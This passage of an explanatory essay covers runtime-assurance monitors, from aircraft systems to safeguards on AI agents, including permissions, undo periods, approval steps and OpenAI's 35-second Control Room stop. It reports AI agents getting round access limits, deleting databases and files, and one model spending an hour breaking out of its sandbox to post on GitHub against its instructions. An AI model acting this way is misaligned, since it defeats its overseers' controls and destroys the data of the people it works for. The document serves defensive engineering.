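A monitor enforces only the limits someone has specified. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, so Lockheed Martin and the US government had to develop a separate system to prevent collisions between aircraft. If the controller's designers didn't anticipate a requirement, as in the problem Rushby describes, the monitor's designers may well miss it too, so runtime assurance can't replace hazard analysis.

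The monitor and the controller can also share a fault. A monitor that used the same angle-of-attack sensor as MCAS would have accepted the false reading. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations for NASA, therefore says that conditions that disable the main system must not disable its monitor. This is difficult when both need the same information. If a new radio mast is missing from a terrain map, for example, a monitor that relies on the map can't protect a pilot who hasn't seen the mast.

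Some systems have no safe backup. A lander in mid-descent can't stop, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Brat and Pai want engineers to verify that the backup is safe in any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it.

F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but the delay τ must then include the person's takeover time. In the braking example, adding the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds raises the switching distance from 39 to 119 metres. That distance is enough only if the driver takes over at least as quickly as average and immediately brakes fully.

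Finally, a check can take too long. An article in Aerospace America describes runtime assurance as "a time and computation budget" and contrasts planning decisions, which may allow seconds for a check, with perception decisions due in milliseconds. If the car in the braking example can detect obstacles at 60 metres, its total delay must stay below about 1.3 seconds, of which the brakes take 0.3. A more thorough 2-second check would catch more errors in theory but would finish too late to prevent this collision. To use that check, the car would have to drive more slowly or detect obstacles from further away.

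### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor that can overrule a pilot is itself strong automation, as MCAS was. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automatic safeguards can fail and make the crew's task harder. Missed detections delayed or misdirected diagnosis, and false alerts led crews to act inappropriately. Automation could also counteract or overrule crews trying to fix the problem.

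A monitor is worth having if it prevents more harm than its mistaken interventions cause. Suppose a controller creates a deadly situation once per 1,000 hours and a monitor catches 99% of these, leaving one accident per 100,000 hours. If the monitor also intervenes needlessly once per 1,000 hours, and 1% of those interventions cause an accident, that adds another accident per 100,000 hours. The total is one accident per 50,000 hours, which is one-fiftieth of the rate without a monitor.

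With a much better controller, which creates a deadly situation only once per 200,000 hours, adding the same monitor makes the system twice as dangerous. The monitor's needless interventions cause about one accident per 100,000 hours, and these make up nearly all the accidents that remain.

Brat and Pai treat the monitor as a possible source of hazards. They recommend making it simpler than the system it watches and as independent of that system as possible, and including its failures in the safety analysis. They also hold that a monitor needs at least as much assurance as the system itself. A short rule about height and speed is much easier to verify than a neural network, so a monitor that simple doesn't need a second one to watch it. But its independence is hard to confirm. The re-analysis that Woods describes found that complex automation can hide connections that turn apparently redundant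 parts into a single point of failure.

The type of backup matters at least as much, and designers should prefer one that does little harm if it activates at the wrong moment. If Auto GCAS activates wrongly at a safe height, the aircraft usually just climbs and the pilot can override it, although a sudden pull-up could be dangerous with another aircraft directly above. When MCAS activated wrongly, it pushed the aircraft towards the ground.

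### Limits on software agents

Software agents can use the same arrangement. The language model is the untrusted controller, and a program between the model and its tools acts as monitor and switch. The backup is often simpler than in a vehicle because the program can usually just refuse a command, though stopping halfway through a database upgrade may be an exception. But a single command can take the system from a completely safe state to one that can't be recovered. The program therefore has to check each command before it runs, and should allow it only if somebody could still undo its worst plausible result.

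A program can't always predict what a command will do, so engineers also restrict the environment the agent runs in. The evidence for these restrictions comes mostly from individual incidents rather than controlled comparisons.

Narrow permissions block an action even if the model attempts it. A token that could only change web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But permissions are only as effective as their enforcement, and agents got round an access limit in 100 of the 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems during internal use of a model trained for long tasks. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The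 model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI notes that earlier models had given up, so a limit that held for one model may fail for a more persistent one.

Delayed deletion makes it possible to undo a deletion for a limited time. A company that deletes 2% of its data each day and keeps the deleted data for 48 hours needs only about 4% more storage. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within those 48 hours and the agent can't also permanently erase the deleted data.

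Separate backups can help people recover from mistakes they notice later. Railway's offsite copies, for example, eventually brought back the PocketOS data. But a backup restores only what it contains, so a company that backs up once a day can still lose a day's work.

Approval steps require a person to authorize dangerous commands before the system carries them out. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish this from supervision in which a person can only interrupt the system. They recommend approval where errors could cause major harm, and full automation within preset limits where people are too slow to respond, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. They base their argument on regulation and crisis research and did not test their scheme.

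How well approval works depends on how many requests a person receives. In the earlier example, 50 agents each issue 1,000 commands a day, with a wrong and irreversible command every two days.

| Share of commands that need approval | Requests per day | Time for each, in an 8-hour day | Wrong requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 9.6 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 11.5 seconds | 1 in 5,000 |

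One person can read 50 approval requests carefully, but vigilance research shows that people do badly at tasks like checking 2,500 requests when nearly all of them are harmless. Systems should therefore require human approval only for commands that nothing else can make reversible.

After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it to ask the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those it missed were all of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own fix on failures it already knew about.

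These safeguards are most useful together. Suppose narrow permissions block half of the wrong commands in the example, an undo period allows recovery from 90% of the rest, and separate backups allow recovery from 95% of what remains. Permanent losses fall from one every two days to one every 800 days. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one account can change permissions, cancel the undo period and delete the backups, a single mistake can defeat all three.

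### Nine seconds and thirty-five seconds

An emergency stop seems to offer a simpler answer. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job must request permission each time it needs more output from the model, and Control Room stops the job by having those requests refused. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten this delay.

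Control Room covers research jobs, not customers' agents, so it would not have applied to PocketOS. A 35-second stop could also have come too late. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account, so a halt ordered the moment it began could have taken effect 26 seconds after it ended. Even an instant stop might have failed, because the agent had already sent its one request to Railway, and stopping the model doesn't cancel a request.

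A fast halt is much more useful against harm that builds up over time. The table applies a hypothetical 35-second stop to failures described earlier, assuming that it ends all activity and that someone orders it as soon as the harm begins.

| Failure | Actual course | With the 35-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Database deleted in 9 seconds | Nothing saved |
| Claude Code deletion | 48,218 files in 103 seconds | About two-thirds of the files saved |
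| Knight Capital | Over $460 million in 45 minutes | About $6 million lost |
| OpenAI's sandbox escape | One hour to find a weakness | Prevented, if ordered when the search began |

In practice, stopping a job takes longer than 35 seconds, because that figure covers only the last step, after someone or something has detected the problem and decided to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. With a 30-minute delay added, all the files would be gone and Knight would have lost over $300 million, but a stop could still interrupt an hour-long search for a weakness. Some responses are faster, because OpenAI's monitors can pause a risky job without waiting for a person.

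A failure in Control Room itself also blocks model output, so a broken stop system can't leave a job running unchecked. This suits research, where interrupting a job normally wastes only time and computing power. An aircraft's flight controls could not use the same rule, because they need a backup that keeps the aircraft flying.

A stop command limits further harmful actions, but it can't reverse the one that prompted it. Where the first action can do unacceptable harm, protection has to be in place beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one such protection, keeping models in sandboxed environments during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet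 anyway.
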